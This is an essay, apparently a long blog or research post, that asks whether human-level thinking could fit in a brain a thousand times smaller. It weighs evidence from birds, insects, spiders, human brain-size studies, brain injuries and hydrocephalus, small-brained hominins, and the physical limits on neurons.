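The highest neuron count for a songbird is 2.17 billion, about a thirteenth of the estimated 28 billion in a chimpanzee's brain. In the pallium, the chimpanzee has roughly six times as many neurons. If ravens think as well as chimpanzees, dense packing cannot be the whole explanation, and ravens must also get more out of each neuron. That kind of efficiency would matter most for the alien.

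The most thorough comparison is by Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted a set of tests that other researchers had designed for children and apes so that ravens could answer with their beaks. Eight hand-raised ravens took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, although one stopped cooperating during the second round.

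Nine tasks were about the physical world and six were about social life. In one physical task, an experimenter hid food in one of two cups and shook that cup so that the food rattled. In a harder version, the experimenter shook only the empty cup, and the raven had to work out from the silence that the food was in the other. In another physical task, the ravens chose between two piles of treats. The social tasks included following a person's gaze upwards and choosing the cup that a person was trying to reach.

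The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities and on working out what a person intended. They scored slightly lower on cause and effect and on communication. They were clearly worse at spatial tasks, such as tracking food hidden under a cup while the cups changed places. Pika and colleagues found this surprising, because ravens hide food in the wild and have to find it again.

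The ravens scored about as well at four months old as at sixteen months. If the tests are sound, ravens reach ape-like performance with very little experience, which is another of the alien's possible advantages. But the similar scores might also mean that the tests don't measure what ravens learn as they grow up.

There are several reasons to doubt that the ravens had shown ape-level intelligence:

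- Macaques and baboons had scored about as well as the apes on most of the same tests. If the tests barely separate monkeys from apes, a raven that matches an ape on them might be no cleverer than a monkey.
- Chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children do about equally well on the physical tasks, so a good score is a long way from adult human ability.
- Four species of parrot, including the grey parrot, scored no better than chance on the tests overall. This is hard to square with what Pepperberg's parrot Alex could do.

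Pika and colleagues suggest that the parrots' poor results may have had more to do with who tested them. Two people who had hand-raised the ravens tested them, while the parrots were tested by ten familiar experimenters who had not raised them and four unfamiliar assistants. If that explains the difference, the tests partly measure how comfortable a bird is with its examiner, which also makes the ravens' scores harder to interpret.

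### A perfect score on the cylinder test

The transparent cylinder test from MacLean's study has the opposite weakness of being too easy for clever animals. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016), Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the test to five ravens, ten jackdaws and ten New Caledonian crows, with ten trials each. The table compares the birds' scores with those of some of MacLean's mammals.

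| | Brain volume | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% |
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
| Orangutan | 377 cm³ | 99% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% |
| Bonobo | 341 cm³ | 95% |
| Coyote | 85 cm³ | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 cm³ | 80% |

On one test, jackdaws scored higher on average than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times larger. Coyotes also beat gorillas, which suggests that differences among the top scores are a poor measure of intelligence. Once an animal gets nearly every trial right, the test can't measure how much more it could do.

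Prior experience also matters, and all of Kabadayi's birds had encountered transparent surfaces before. Four of the seven bird species in MacLean's study improved during the ten trials, so their early mistakes may have come from unfamiliarity with clear plastic rather than poor self-control. Some of the corvids' few failures were also ambiguous, because the bird nudged the tube or seemed to examine how it was attached.

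The results show that an animal doesn't need a large brain to restrain this kind of impulse, but they don't show that a raven, with a thirteenth as many neurons, can do everything a chimpanzee can.

### Matching birds and monkeys by neuron count

Comparing birds and primates with the same number of neurons is a more direct way to find out whether birds get more from each neuron. AI Impacts did this with the four animals in the first table, comparing the macaw with the squirrel monkey (just over 3 billion neurons each) and the grey parrot with the owl monkey (about half as many each).

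Tegan McCaslin, who ran the study, searched journals for reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild. She left out anything that involved training or contact with people, which excluded Alex. She then wrote summaries that hid, as far as possible, whether each animal was a bird or a primate. Eighty-three people, mostly online workers, rated how cognitively complex the behaviour seemed and how much each type of behaviour reveals about intelligence.

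The raters put the primates ahead on finding their way and choosing shelter, and the birds slightly ahead on social life, so neither group was consistently preferred. The raters preferred the two animals with more neurons, mainly because of tool use, which they considered the most informative category. In that category, the animals with more neurons scored about 3.7 points higher than the others. No other difference between two animals was larger than 1.5 points.

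That gap depends on missing evidence. McCaslin found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, and treated both as if they never use tools. Yet grey parrots have used tools in captivity, and researchers have studied both animals less in the wild than they have squirrel monkeys. Much of the information about grey parrots came from two sources by the same author. If different evidence had been missing, the raters might have reached a different verdict.

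McCaslin (2019), *Primates vs birds*, acknowledges that the ratings came from non-experts and that nobody had tested whether the method correctly ranks animals whose order is already clear, such as humans and chimpanzees. The study covered only four kinds of animal and did not include crows, so it can't rule out that crows do better per neuron than parrots.

Even so, it addressed the right question, and its result doesn't support the idea that birds think as well as primates with far fewer neurons. McCaslin's impression was that evolution had gained a lot by "just throwing more neurons at the problem". The similar ratings are also weak evidence that more than one brain layout can work well, since birds and mammals evolved theirs separately.

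### A human brain built from bird neurons

Birds provide good evidence that neurons can be smaller and use less energy than ours, but no clear evidence that fewer neurons can support the same thinking. So suppose we keep all 86 billion human neurons, but pack them as densely as a bird's and have each use as little energy.

At the pigeon's 147 million neurons per gram, the brain would weigh:

86 billion ÷ 147 million per gram ≈ 585 grams

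If each neuron used a third as much energy as a human neuron does, the brain's power use would fall from 20 watts to about 7. A direct calculation from the pigeon's glucose use gives nearly the same answer, 7.5 watts.

The mass depends on which bird supplies the density. The rook and ostrich figures below are for the forebrain only.

| Density taken from | Neurons per milligram | Mass of a brain with 86 billion neurons |
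|---|---|---|
| Rook | 201,000 | 430 g |
| Grey parrot | 182,000 | 470 g |
| Macaw | 150,000 | 570 g |
| Pigeon | 147,000 | 585 g |
| Ostrich | 27,700 | 3,100 g |

With any of the first four, the brain would weigh about a third to two-fifths as much as ours. That is a large saving for an animal that has to carry its brain, but the brain would still be at least 300 times as heavy as the alien's. It would use 7 watts, as much as the entire bodies of 12 to 35 mice. A forecaster would have no reason to change the estimate, because this brain has as many neurons as ours.

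We could save more weight by giving the brain a parrot's proportions. Suppose it kept the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex but had only 10 billion in the cerebellum, instead of our roughly 70 billion. At the macaw's density, a brain with those 26 billion neurons would weigh about 170 grams, which is still more than 100 times as heavy as the alien's. This assumes that we could lose most of our cerebellum without thinking any worse, which nobody has shown.

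All of these calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The heaviest parrot brain in AI Impacts' list, a hyacinth macaw's, weighs 25 grams, so even a 500-gram brain would be twenty times as heavy. A bird brain that large might still be as densely packed with neurons. Ströckens and colleagues report that in songbirds and parrots the pallium's mass grows roughly in proportion to its number of neurons, which implies that the cells don't get much bigger. But the macaw's brain is already less dense than the grey parrot's. AI Impacts suggests that bird brains may have stayed this small because birds need to fly, or because their kind of brain doesn't work well when it is larger. The ostrich doesn't fly, and its brain is much less dense than a parrot's. A brain with as many neurons as a human's, packed at the ostrich's density, would weigh more than twice as much as ours.

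## What can an insect do with a million neurons?

A bumblebee's brain is about the size of a sesame seed and has around one million neurons, according to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*. A human brain shrunk a thousandfold would have 86 million. If bees could think about as well as apes, the small-brained alien would have more than enough neurons. Bees that could do this would also be strong evidence that fewer neurons can do the same thinking, which the studies of birds did not provide.

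### A bee and a ball

Over a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach and left some boxes nearby. The chimpanzee stacked the boxes and climbed them. Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees*, adapted this test for bumblebees. They taught bees that a blue ring on the floor meant sugar, then moved the ring to a ceiling too high for a standing bee to reach and too low for it to fly under. To reach the ring, a bee had to roll a small polystyrene ball underneath it and climb on top. Each bee had one session of up to 15 minutes, and 16 of 22 succeeded. A few others ignored the ball and hung from the ceiling to drink, which didn't count as a success.

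Bumblebees seem to roll balls for fun, so some might have moved the ball under the ring by luck. The researchers therefore put up barriers that hid the ring from the ball's starting point. About 80% of a new group still succeeded, according to Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026). In another version, the bees remembered which of two compartments held the ring and rolled the ball into it without seeing the ring on the way, so they were not just steering towards something visible.

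The bees had more relevant experience than some of the publicity implied. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that they "had never been trained to roll the ball", but the team's notes on its data show that some groups had already moved a ball to get at a reward. Those bees still had to discover that a ball could be used as a step, but they knew that moving one could lead to a reward.

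The experiment shows that a million neurons are enough for this task, much as the cylinder test showed that a jackdaw's brain is enough to keep it from bumping into a clear tube. Olli Loukola, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive ability, but his experiment can't show that.

Bees can also learn to move balls by watching. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) taught bees where a ball belonged, then rewarded them for moving a displaced ball there. Bees learned better if they had watched a real or model bee move the ball than if they had watched a magnet drag it. The demonstrators moved balls a long way, but the observers used whichever ball was closest to the target, even if it was a different colour. They had apparently learned the goal of the task, not just a set of movements.

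### A trick that no bee discovered alone

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a puzzle box that takes two steps to open. A bee has to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab to uncover sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 days, and a third colony for 24 days, but no bee opened one. To train bees to demonstrate the solution, the researchers had to put an extra reward under the blue tab and gradually take it away, which took about two days per bee.

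Bridges and colleagues then let 15 untrained bees forage alongside demonstrators for 30 to 40 sessions. Five learned to open the box, although none had ever found a reward under the blue tab. The researchers believe this is the first evidence that a non-human animal can learn from others something it could not work out alone.

The five successful observers may not have needed to understand the box. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed past both in one continuous movement. All five successful observers had watched squeezers, and the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed to learn. With so few bees, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing merges the two steps into one. An observer following closely behind makes almost the same movement, so it could link the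 movement to the sugar by ordinary association.

### A spider that plans its route

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by taking a roundabout path to a good place to attack from. Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) note in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that estimates even for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands.

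In one experiment, a *Portia* spider climbed a tower and saw two displays, one of lures made from prey spiders and one of dead leaves. A separate walkway led to each, and the apparatus was surrounded by water because *Portia* avoids getting wet. To reach the lures, the spider had to climb down and walk away from them to the start of the correct walkway. Once the spider left the tower, the researchers removed both displays, so it had to rely on memory. With no training and one attempt each, 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

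*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders all chose the correct path more often than chance in a two-path test of this kind. The spiders seemed to fix on the start of the correct path as they climbed down, so they may have traced the path by eye from the tower and remembered only where it began. That would take much less memory than a map of the whole route.

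Cross and colleagues consider the ability innate, because the spiders had no chance to practise. They argue that innate behaviour can still be flexible, and the spiders did cope with an apparatus they had never seen. But the task was still a hunting problem, and evolution has shaped *Portia* to hunt.

### Do bees know that zero is less than one?

Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, trained honeybees to choose between pictures showing different numbers of shapes, from one to six. Some bees found sugar water at the picture with fewer shapes and bitter quinine at the other, while others learned the reverse. Given a choice between one shape and a blank picture, the bees trained to pick fewer shapes chose the blank 63% of the time, according to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*. The researchers concluded that bees can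 rank zero below other numbers. But the bees failed to choose zero over two, which should have been easier.

Other features of a picture tend to change with the number of shapes. Howard's pictures all had the same total black area, which creates a problem of its own. If an area A is divided into n equal squares, each square has sides of length √(A/n), and the total length of the edges is:

4n × √(A/n) = 4√(nA)

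Four squares have twice as much edge as one square with the same total area. A bee could choose the picture with less edge and appear to understand "fewer" without tracking number. A blank picture has no edges, so such a bee would treat it as the lowest.

*Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks* (MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pictures from the same set. Twenty honeybees learned to choose pictures with more or fewer shapes and scored 71% when the shapes were new. The researchers then showed them pictures that all had two shapes, but some had more edge, a wider overall outline and higher spatial frequency (more frequent changes between light and dark). Bees that relied on number should have had no preference, but the tested bees followed the other features about two-thirds of the time. When number and these features favored different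 pictures, the bees followed the features 63% of the time. A nine-neuron model that responded only to spatial frequency also reproduced the zero results.

Howard and others have since replied. *Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier analysis left out low spatial frequencies, which are fundamental to how bees see. It recalculates the figures for a bee's eyesight and concludes that the bees were responding to number, not spatial frequency. This weakens the nine-neuron model as an explanation, but it doesn't explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred some pictures when the number of shapes was equal. Those bees could have been using edge length or the overall outline.

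Researchers have found clearer shortcuts in other tasks. Bumblebees that have learned to pull a string for food prefer an intact string to a cut one. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks* concludes that they match what they see to a remembered image, and only after experience with strings, rather than understanding how strings work. New Caledonian crows showed a similar weakness, with no significant preference for the connected string when they couldn't see the effect of their pulling.

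### Counting with four neurons

Even if bees do track number, they may need very little brain to do it. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) simulated a counting circuit with just four units. It works because bees fly over the shapes one by one, so close that they see only a patch one or two centimetres wide.

- The brightness unit responds whenever the view changes between light and dark.
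- The recent-change unit gets a strong signal from the brightness unit, so a single change pushes it close to its maximum.
- The tally unit gets a weak signal from the brightness unit, so it rises a little with each change.
- The evaluation unit subtracts the tally from the recent-change signal. Its output falls as the bee passes more shapes.

A bee looking for two shapes and avoiding four leaves if the evaluation drops below about 0.8, and lands if it finishes the scan before that happens. To look for the larger number, it does the opposite. The circuit can tell numbers apart up to a limit between four and six, and it treats a blank picture as the lowest number. Like real animals, it does worse when two numbers are close together.

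An earlier model that processed the whole picture at once needed 480 units, plus 50 for input, to handle up to five items. The bee's method needs far fewer units but takes longer, because the bee must fly over every shape. The figure of four also leaves out the neurons that process vision, steer the bee and stop it from visiting the same shape twice. Vasas and Chittka accept that a real brain might need tens of neurons to overcome noise in its signals.

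The circuit also couldn't learn a slightly different task, picking the middle of three numbers, because it evaluates each picture separately. Vasas and Chittka predict that bees would fail at this too, so researchers could use the task to test whether bees count this way.

### What do bigger brains add?

If small circuits can do so much, it is unclear why any animal needs a big brain. Chittka and Niven (2009), in *Are bigger brains better?*, argue that large animals have bigger brains partly because, for physical reasons, they need larger neurons. Large brains also contain more copies of the same circuits, which make the senses more precise, add detail to perception, let the brain process more things at once and increase storage. They doubt that these extra circuits produce the new kinds of behaviour people often expect from a bigger brain, and suspect that how the brain is divided into parts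 and connected matters more.

The alien might therefore be able to do without many of our duplicate circuits. But those duplicates could still make a large difference to thinking if, as Scott Alexander suggested, extra neurons help a person hold a problem clearly in mind. Science and language also require a lot of stored knowledge, so the alien might need the extra storage too.

Cross and colleagues also raise the possibility that large brains work differently from small ones. In primates, signals can circulate through populations of neurons too large to fit in a spider's brain. Nobody has shown that human reasoning depends on this circulation, but insects' success on smaller problems can't rule it out.

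### Complete brains on a tiny scale

The fruit fly's brain is even smaller than the bee's, and researchers have mapped all of it. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses in one adult female. That is about 360 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 6,000 in the human cortex. Yet flies can walk, fly, court and learn which smells to avoid.

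The diagram also shows how sparse the wiring is. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* counts about 2.7 million connections between pairs of neurons, after leaving out the weakest. Each neuron sends signals to about 19 others on average, and only about one in 7,000 possible connections exists. Sparse wiring can't by itself explain how the fly does so much with so few neurons, because the human cortex as a whole is wired even more sparsely. With roughly 6,000 synapses, a typical cortical neuron can connect to at most about one in 2.7 million of the cortex's 16 billion neurons.

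Researchers have used the map to trace paths from light-sensing cells in the fly's eye to the neurons that carry commands out of its brain. These paths suggest how seeing something could lead to a movement, although a wiring diagram alone can't confirm that the circuit works that way. This kind of evidence would make the alien believable, but the fly's abilities are much more modest.

In 2012, the entomologist Alexey Polilov reported that the wasp *Megaphragma mymaripenne*, which is about a fifth of a millimetre long, has only about 7,400 neurons. Nearly all of them lose their nuclei before adulthood, which saves space. The adult can still fly and find other insects' eggs, in which it lays its own. But it lives for only a few days, so neurons without nuclei might not suit an animal that needs decades to learn. Axons also can't carry signals reliably below a certain thickness.

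### Many cheap skills are not a general mind

Honeybees dance to tell each other the distance and direction of food, but no insect has shown open-ended language or built up technology over generations. Bridges and colleagues note that nobody has confirmed culture in wild bumblebees of the species they studied. This may have as much to do with the bees' life cycle as with their brains. In temperate regions, colonies usually last only one generation, and the young queens that survive have little chance to learn from experienced bees.

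Suppose a skill like counting takes 50 neurons. A bee's million neurons could hold 20,000 such circuits, and the alien's 86 million could hold 1.7 million. That would be plenty if human-level cognition were a long list of separate skills. But the alien would also have to learn skills that neither evolution nor a designer had given it, and combine them when it met a new problem. Vasas and Chittka designed their circuit for one kind of task, and it has no way of rewiring itself for another. A single skill can need very few neurons even if general ability needs many, just as a program can beat any human at chess on modest hardware and be unable to do anything else.

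Bees have some general ability, since they can learn to roll balls and open boxes, which they never do in the wild. To find out how general this ability is, researchers could give the same bees many unrelated tasks. Cross and colleagues describe a study that tested 56 mice in the same way, on five learning tasks. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in their scores.

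## How much does brain size matter among humans?

People can all take the same intelligence test, which avoids one of the main problems with comparing species, but healthy human brains don't differ much in size. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, analysed brain scans of about 20,000 British volunteers aged 44 to 81. The average volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 111. About 95% of such people would have brains between 950 and 1,390 cubic centimetres, and the top of that range is only about one and a half times the bottom. To learn the effects of having a much smaller brain, we have to study people who lost part of their brain or were born without part of it, and extinct relatives with small skulls.

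### How many IQ points is a bigger brain worth?

Researchers could not measure living people's brains well until MRI scanners arrived in the late 1980s. The first study to compare MRI scans with intelligence, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and test scores among 40 college students (Nave, Jung and colleagues, *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, 2018). A correlation of 1 would mean that volume predicts scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict them. Later studies with larger samples found smaller correlations.

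*Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015) pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, repeated the analysis with more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24 for healthy participants. They also tried 432 reasonable ways of choosing and analysing the studies, which gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, most of them in the 0.20s.

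Two studies of UK Biobank, the health project that supplied the British scans, were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before analysing the data. Nave and colleagues used a two-minute, 13-question test and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores. Cox and colleagues combined four tests into one estimate of general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.276. The higher figure is probably more accurate, because a short test measures intelligence imprecisely, which lowers the measured correlation.

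Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain Volume and Intelligence*, argue for a higher correlation of about 0.40, based on the best tests. Pietschnig and colleagues agree that better tests give stronger correlations, but none of their 432 analyses reached 0.40. They also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish strong results than weak ones, and consider even their own estimates somewhat inflated.

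IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. If r is the correlation, then:

share of variation explained = r²

expected IQ points per standard deviation of brain volume = 15 × r

| Estimate | Correlation | Variation explained | IQ points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nave and colleagues | 0.19 | 4% | 2.9 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 |
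| Cox and colleagues | 0.276 | 8% | 4.1 |
| Gignac and Bates | 0.40 | 16% | 6.0 |

If the correlation between brain size and IQ is 0.24, then of two people picked at random, the one with the bigger brain would have the higher IQ only about 58% of the time. Even if the correlation is 0.276, we would expect someone with an IQ of 130 to have a brain only about 5% larger than average.

We can't use these figures to predict IQ for brains far outside the normal range. By Cox's estimate, IQ is 4.1 points lower for every 111 cubic centimetres less brain volume. If that held at all sizes, someone with no brain would be 10.5 standard deviations below average in brain size and have an IQ of 56. The relationship must get much steeper somewhere below the sizes in these studies, but the correlation doesn't show where.

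### Does the extra tissue cause the higher scores?

People with bigger brains might score higher for reasons unrelated to brain size. A well-fed child from a rich family might grow a larger head and also go to a better school. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, because they share parents and usually a home, and each inherits a random mix of their parents' genes.

Early sibling studies, with fewer than 100 people each, found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher on intelligence tests. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) studied about 1,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.18 within families. The earlier studies were probably too small to detect a correlation that weak. Family background may explain some of the correlation between brain size and intelligence in the general population,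 but it doesn't seem to explain all of it.

Genetic studies also suggest that size has some effect. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, found that gene variants linked to larger brains also tend to be linked to higher intelligence, with a genetic correlation of 0.24. According to *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, variants that give babies larger heads are linked to higher test scores later, while variants that make babies heavier or longer are not. This makes it less likely that the link between head size and test scores just reflects healthy growth in general.

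A gene could still enlarge the brain and separately improve how its neurons connect, in which case the extra size might not raise intelligence. Genetic estimates from unrelated people may also be too high. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* compared 178,076 siblings and found that the apparent effects of genes on cognitive ability were smaller than in unrelated people.

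Intelligence clearly depends on more than brain size. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 standard deviations. If each standard deviation added 4.1 IQ points, men would score nearly six points higher on average, yet Cox and colleagues note that studies find little or no difference. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate. People with abnormally enlarged brains typically score below average, according to the University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*. The alien therefore has a very modest precedent in women, whose brains are roughly a tenth smaller than men's and do just as well.

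### Growing up with one hemisphere

Some children have epilepsy so severe that surgeons remove the half of the brain where the seizures start, an operation called a hemispherectomy. In a newer version, hemispherotomy, they leave most of the tissue in place but cut its connections, so it no longer contributes to thinking. Either way, the child keeps about half a working cortex, with roughly 8 billion neurons.

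Outcomes of hemispherotomy vary widely. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* describes 23 patients, six of whom were too cognitively impaired to take part in ordinary social life. The others could all attend an ordinary school or one adapted for their physical disabilities, and two of them completed university and have driving licences. The surgeons had no test scores from before and after the operation, so we can't tell how much ability the patients lost or gained.

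School attendance may also make outcomes look better than they are. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence*, an online essay about people with apparently missing brain tissue, cites a study in which only 5 of 24 adult patients had paid work.

Many of these problems began before surgery. Several of the six most impaired patients already had serious cognitive problems, for example from a head injury or years of uncontrolled seizures. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis* reports that cognition stayed stable after surgery in 64% of 44 people with a disease that inflames and gradually destroys one hemisphere. But removing a hemisphere that has mostly stopped working and causes seizures that disrupt the other one is very different from halving a healthy brain.

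The most striking recoveries involve language, which usually depends on the left hemisphere. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) describes six children who had their language-dominant hemisphere disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Four had already lost some of their language. Over the next three to eight years, the children's verbal comprehension returned to normal, so the remaining hemisphere had taken over. They were still weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. In this field, "normal" may also mean any verbal IQ above 70, which about 98% of people exceed.

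Adults who lose the left hemisphere rarely recover as well as young children do. A young child's brain is still forming its connections, so the remaining tissue can take over lost functions. But language can then crowd out skills that the right hemisphere normally handles, such as judging shapes and distances. The right hemisphere would have room for both if half the cortex were spare.

### Living without a cerebellum

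The cerebellum holds most of our neurons, so a person born without one has only about a fifth of the usual number. This is a much greater loss than a hemispherectomy causes. If such people thought normally, we could leave most of the cerebellum out of a smaller human brain, as in the 170-gram design with a parrot's proportions.

*Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, calls stories of people who did perfectly well without one a "neuromyth". In every well-studied case, the person had problems with movement, such as learning to walk late or slurring their speech. They also had cognitive problems, including delayed language, low intelligence and poor results at school.

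The missing cerebellum may not have caused all of this. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* lists gene mutations, premature birth and bleeding around the time of birth among the causes of the condition, and any of these could also harm other parts of the brain. According to the same paper, small pieces of the cerebellum usually remain, and few patients survive long enough to be studied. People can evidently walk, talk and learn with far fewer neurons than usual, but nobody has documented anyone who does so without impairment.

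### The student with "virtually no brain"

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the cavities inside the brain, called ventricles, and presses the surrounding tissue outwards against the skull. *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* (Lewin, 1980), an article in the journal *Science*, made the condition famous. It quoted the British paediatrician John Lorber on a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who had "virtually no brain". A normal brain has about 4.5 centimetres of tissue between the ventricles and the surface. Lorber said the student's layer was about a millimetre thick.

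If that were literally true, the student would be our best evidence for the alien. But Lorber never published his observations in a scientific journal, according to Discover's *“Is Your Brain Really Necessary?”, Revisited*. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* points out that he didn't say which IQ test the student had taken or when.

The essay also summarises objections by the anthropologist John Hawks:

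- Brain scanners in the 1970s were too crude to show that a layer of tissue was one millimetre thick everywhere.
- Lorber was looking for surprising cases, so his patients were not typical.
- He reportedly claimed that half of the patients whose skulls were more than 95% fluid had IQs above 100. That is the same proportion as in the general population, although many of these patients were severely disabled.

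Two later cases seemed to support Lorber. One was a 2012 paper with dramatic scans of people with hydrocephalus. *Retraction* (2016) explains that the journal withdrew the paper after finding that the images came from outside the researchers' laboratories and that the researchers had not credited the source. The novelist Peter Watts had used one of these scans to illustrate the story of Lorber's student, but the scan was of a different person.

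The other was a French civil servant, a married father of two, who went to hospital with a weak leg. Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier (2007), in *Brain of a white-collar worker*, reported that he had an IQ of 75, lower than about 95% of people. His verbal score was 84 and his non-verbal score was 70. Feuillet told New Scientist that the man's brain looked 50 to 75% smaller than normal, but that his team had judged this by eye without measuring its volume. The man's job and family show that he could live independently with a badly distorted brain, but not that it worked as well as a typical brain.

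A scan can also make it look as if more of the brain is missing than really is. Pressure that builds up slowly can squeeze tissue into a smaller space without killing all of its neurons. The cortex is normally only a few millimetres thick, so a thin layer of tissue could include much of it, with the wiring beneath stretched and flattened. Researchers would have to examine the brain after death to find out how many neurons had survived, and they have hardly ever done this for patients with normal intelligence.

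Some people with hydrocephalus improve once surgeons relieve the pressure, which would be hard to explain if the missing volume had all been dead neurons. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who had surgery for it at 24 recalled needing about ten repetitions to learn a new procedure at work before the operation, and one or two afterwards. This is one person's memory of two different jobs, but it illustrates why a high IQ score doesn't prove that the condition did no harm. The reader earned an engineering degree while ill, and might have found it much easier with a healthy brain. On average, children with hydrocephalus score lower on IQ tests than other children.

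Even in Lorber's version of the story, the student would have much more brain than the alien. If we treat the brain as a ball of 1,350 cubic centimetres, a one-millimetre outer layer has a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres. That is 4% of a normal brain, but it would weigh about 40 times as much as the alien's.

### Two small-brained relatives

Injuries and illnesses show how a human brain functions when something goes wrong. Some extinct human relatives provide a different kind of evidence because their brains were healthy and naturally small.

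*Homo floresiensis*, nicknamed the hobbit, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago. Its best-preserved skull held a brain of about 420 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's and a third the size of ours. The skeleton's primitive wrist bones, and much older small fossils from elsewhere on the island, make it unlikely that the skull belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder, as some researchers argued.

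The same cave contained many stone tools and the bones of an extinct relative of the elephant, some with cut marks. The discoverers also thought the hobbits had used fire. Later dating put the clearest signs of fire at about 41,000 years ago, after the hobbits had probably disappeared, so modern humans more likely made it. The remaining evidence is of toolmaking and butchery, which are impressive for an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain but much less demanding than science.

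Researchers have made bolder claims about *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 460 to 610 cubic centimetres. The palaeoanthropologist Lee Berger and his team, which includes Hawks, have argued that *naledi* carried its dead deep into a cave, buried them there, engraved the walls and used fire for light.

In 2023, researchers argued that *Homo naledi* buried its dead and made engravings, but several expert reviewers found the evidence inadequate. Critics said the bodies could have settled into natural hollows and been covered by sediment, and the researchers had no direct date for the engravings. If *naledi* did bury its dead, a brain less than half the size of ours could support planning and perhaps shared rituals, though nobody claims it could do everything a modern human brain can.

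### Ten halvings

The human evidence suggests that a brain perhaps half the normal size could match human intelligence. Some people with only half a working cortex finish school and hold jobs, and small-brained hominins may have done some things we associate with larger brains. This estimate is generous, because most people who have lost that much tissue have lasting impairments.

Shrinking a brain a thousandfold means halving it about ten times. The first halving takes a 1,400-gram human brain to 700 grams, and the second takes it to 350, slightly less than a chimpanzee's. Eight more would leave about 1.4 grams, and no human or hominin has lived with a brain anywhere near that small. Surviving one halving doesn't show that a brain could survive the next, since the first may use up any spare capacity.

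The failures don't rule out the alien either. A person who has lost a hemisphere is left with part of a brain that was built to work as a whole, and often still has the disease that damaged it. The alien's brain would have been organised from the start to work at 1.4 grams. We can learn from these cases how much damage a human brain can tolerate, but little about how small a differently organised brain could be.

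## How close is the brain to the physical limits on size and energy?

The laws of physics limit how small a working neuron can be and how little energy a computation can use, whatever the layout of the alien's brain. If our neurons are already close to those limits, the alien can't fit 86 billion of them into 1.4 grams by making each one smaller and more efficient, and would have to think with fewer neurons.

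### Where the 20 watts go

Brain cells run on ATP, a molecule they make from glucose and oxygen. They spend much of it pumping ions (charged atoms) across their outer membranes, which maintains a voltage difference between the inside and outside of each cell, called the resting potential. When a neuron fires, ions rush through the membrane and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels along the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release a neurotransmitter, a chemical that lets ions into the next cell. The pumps then have to push these ions back.

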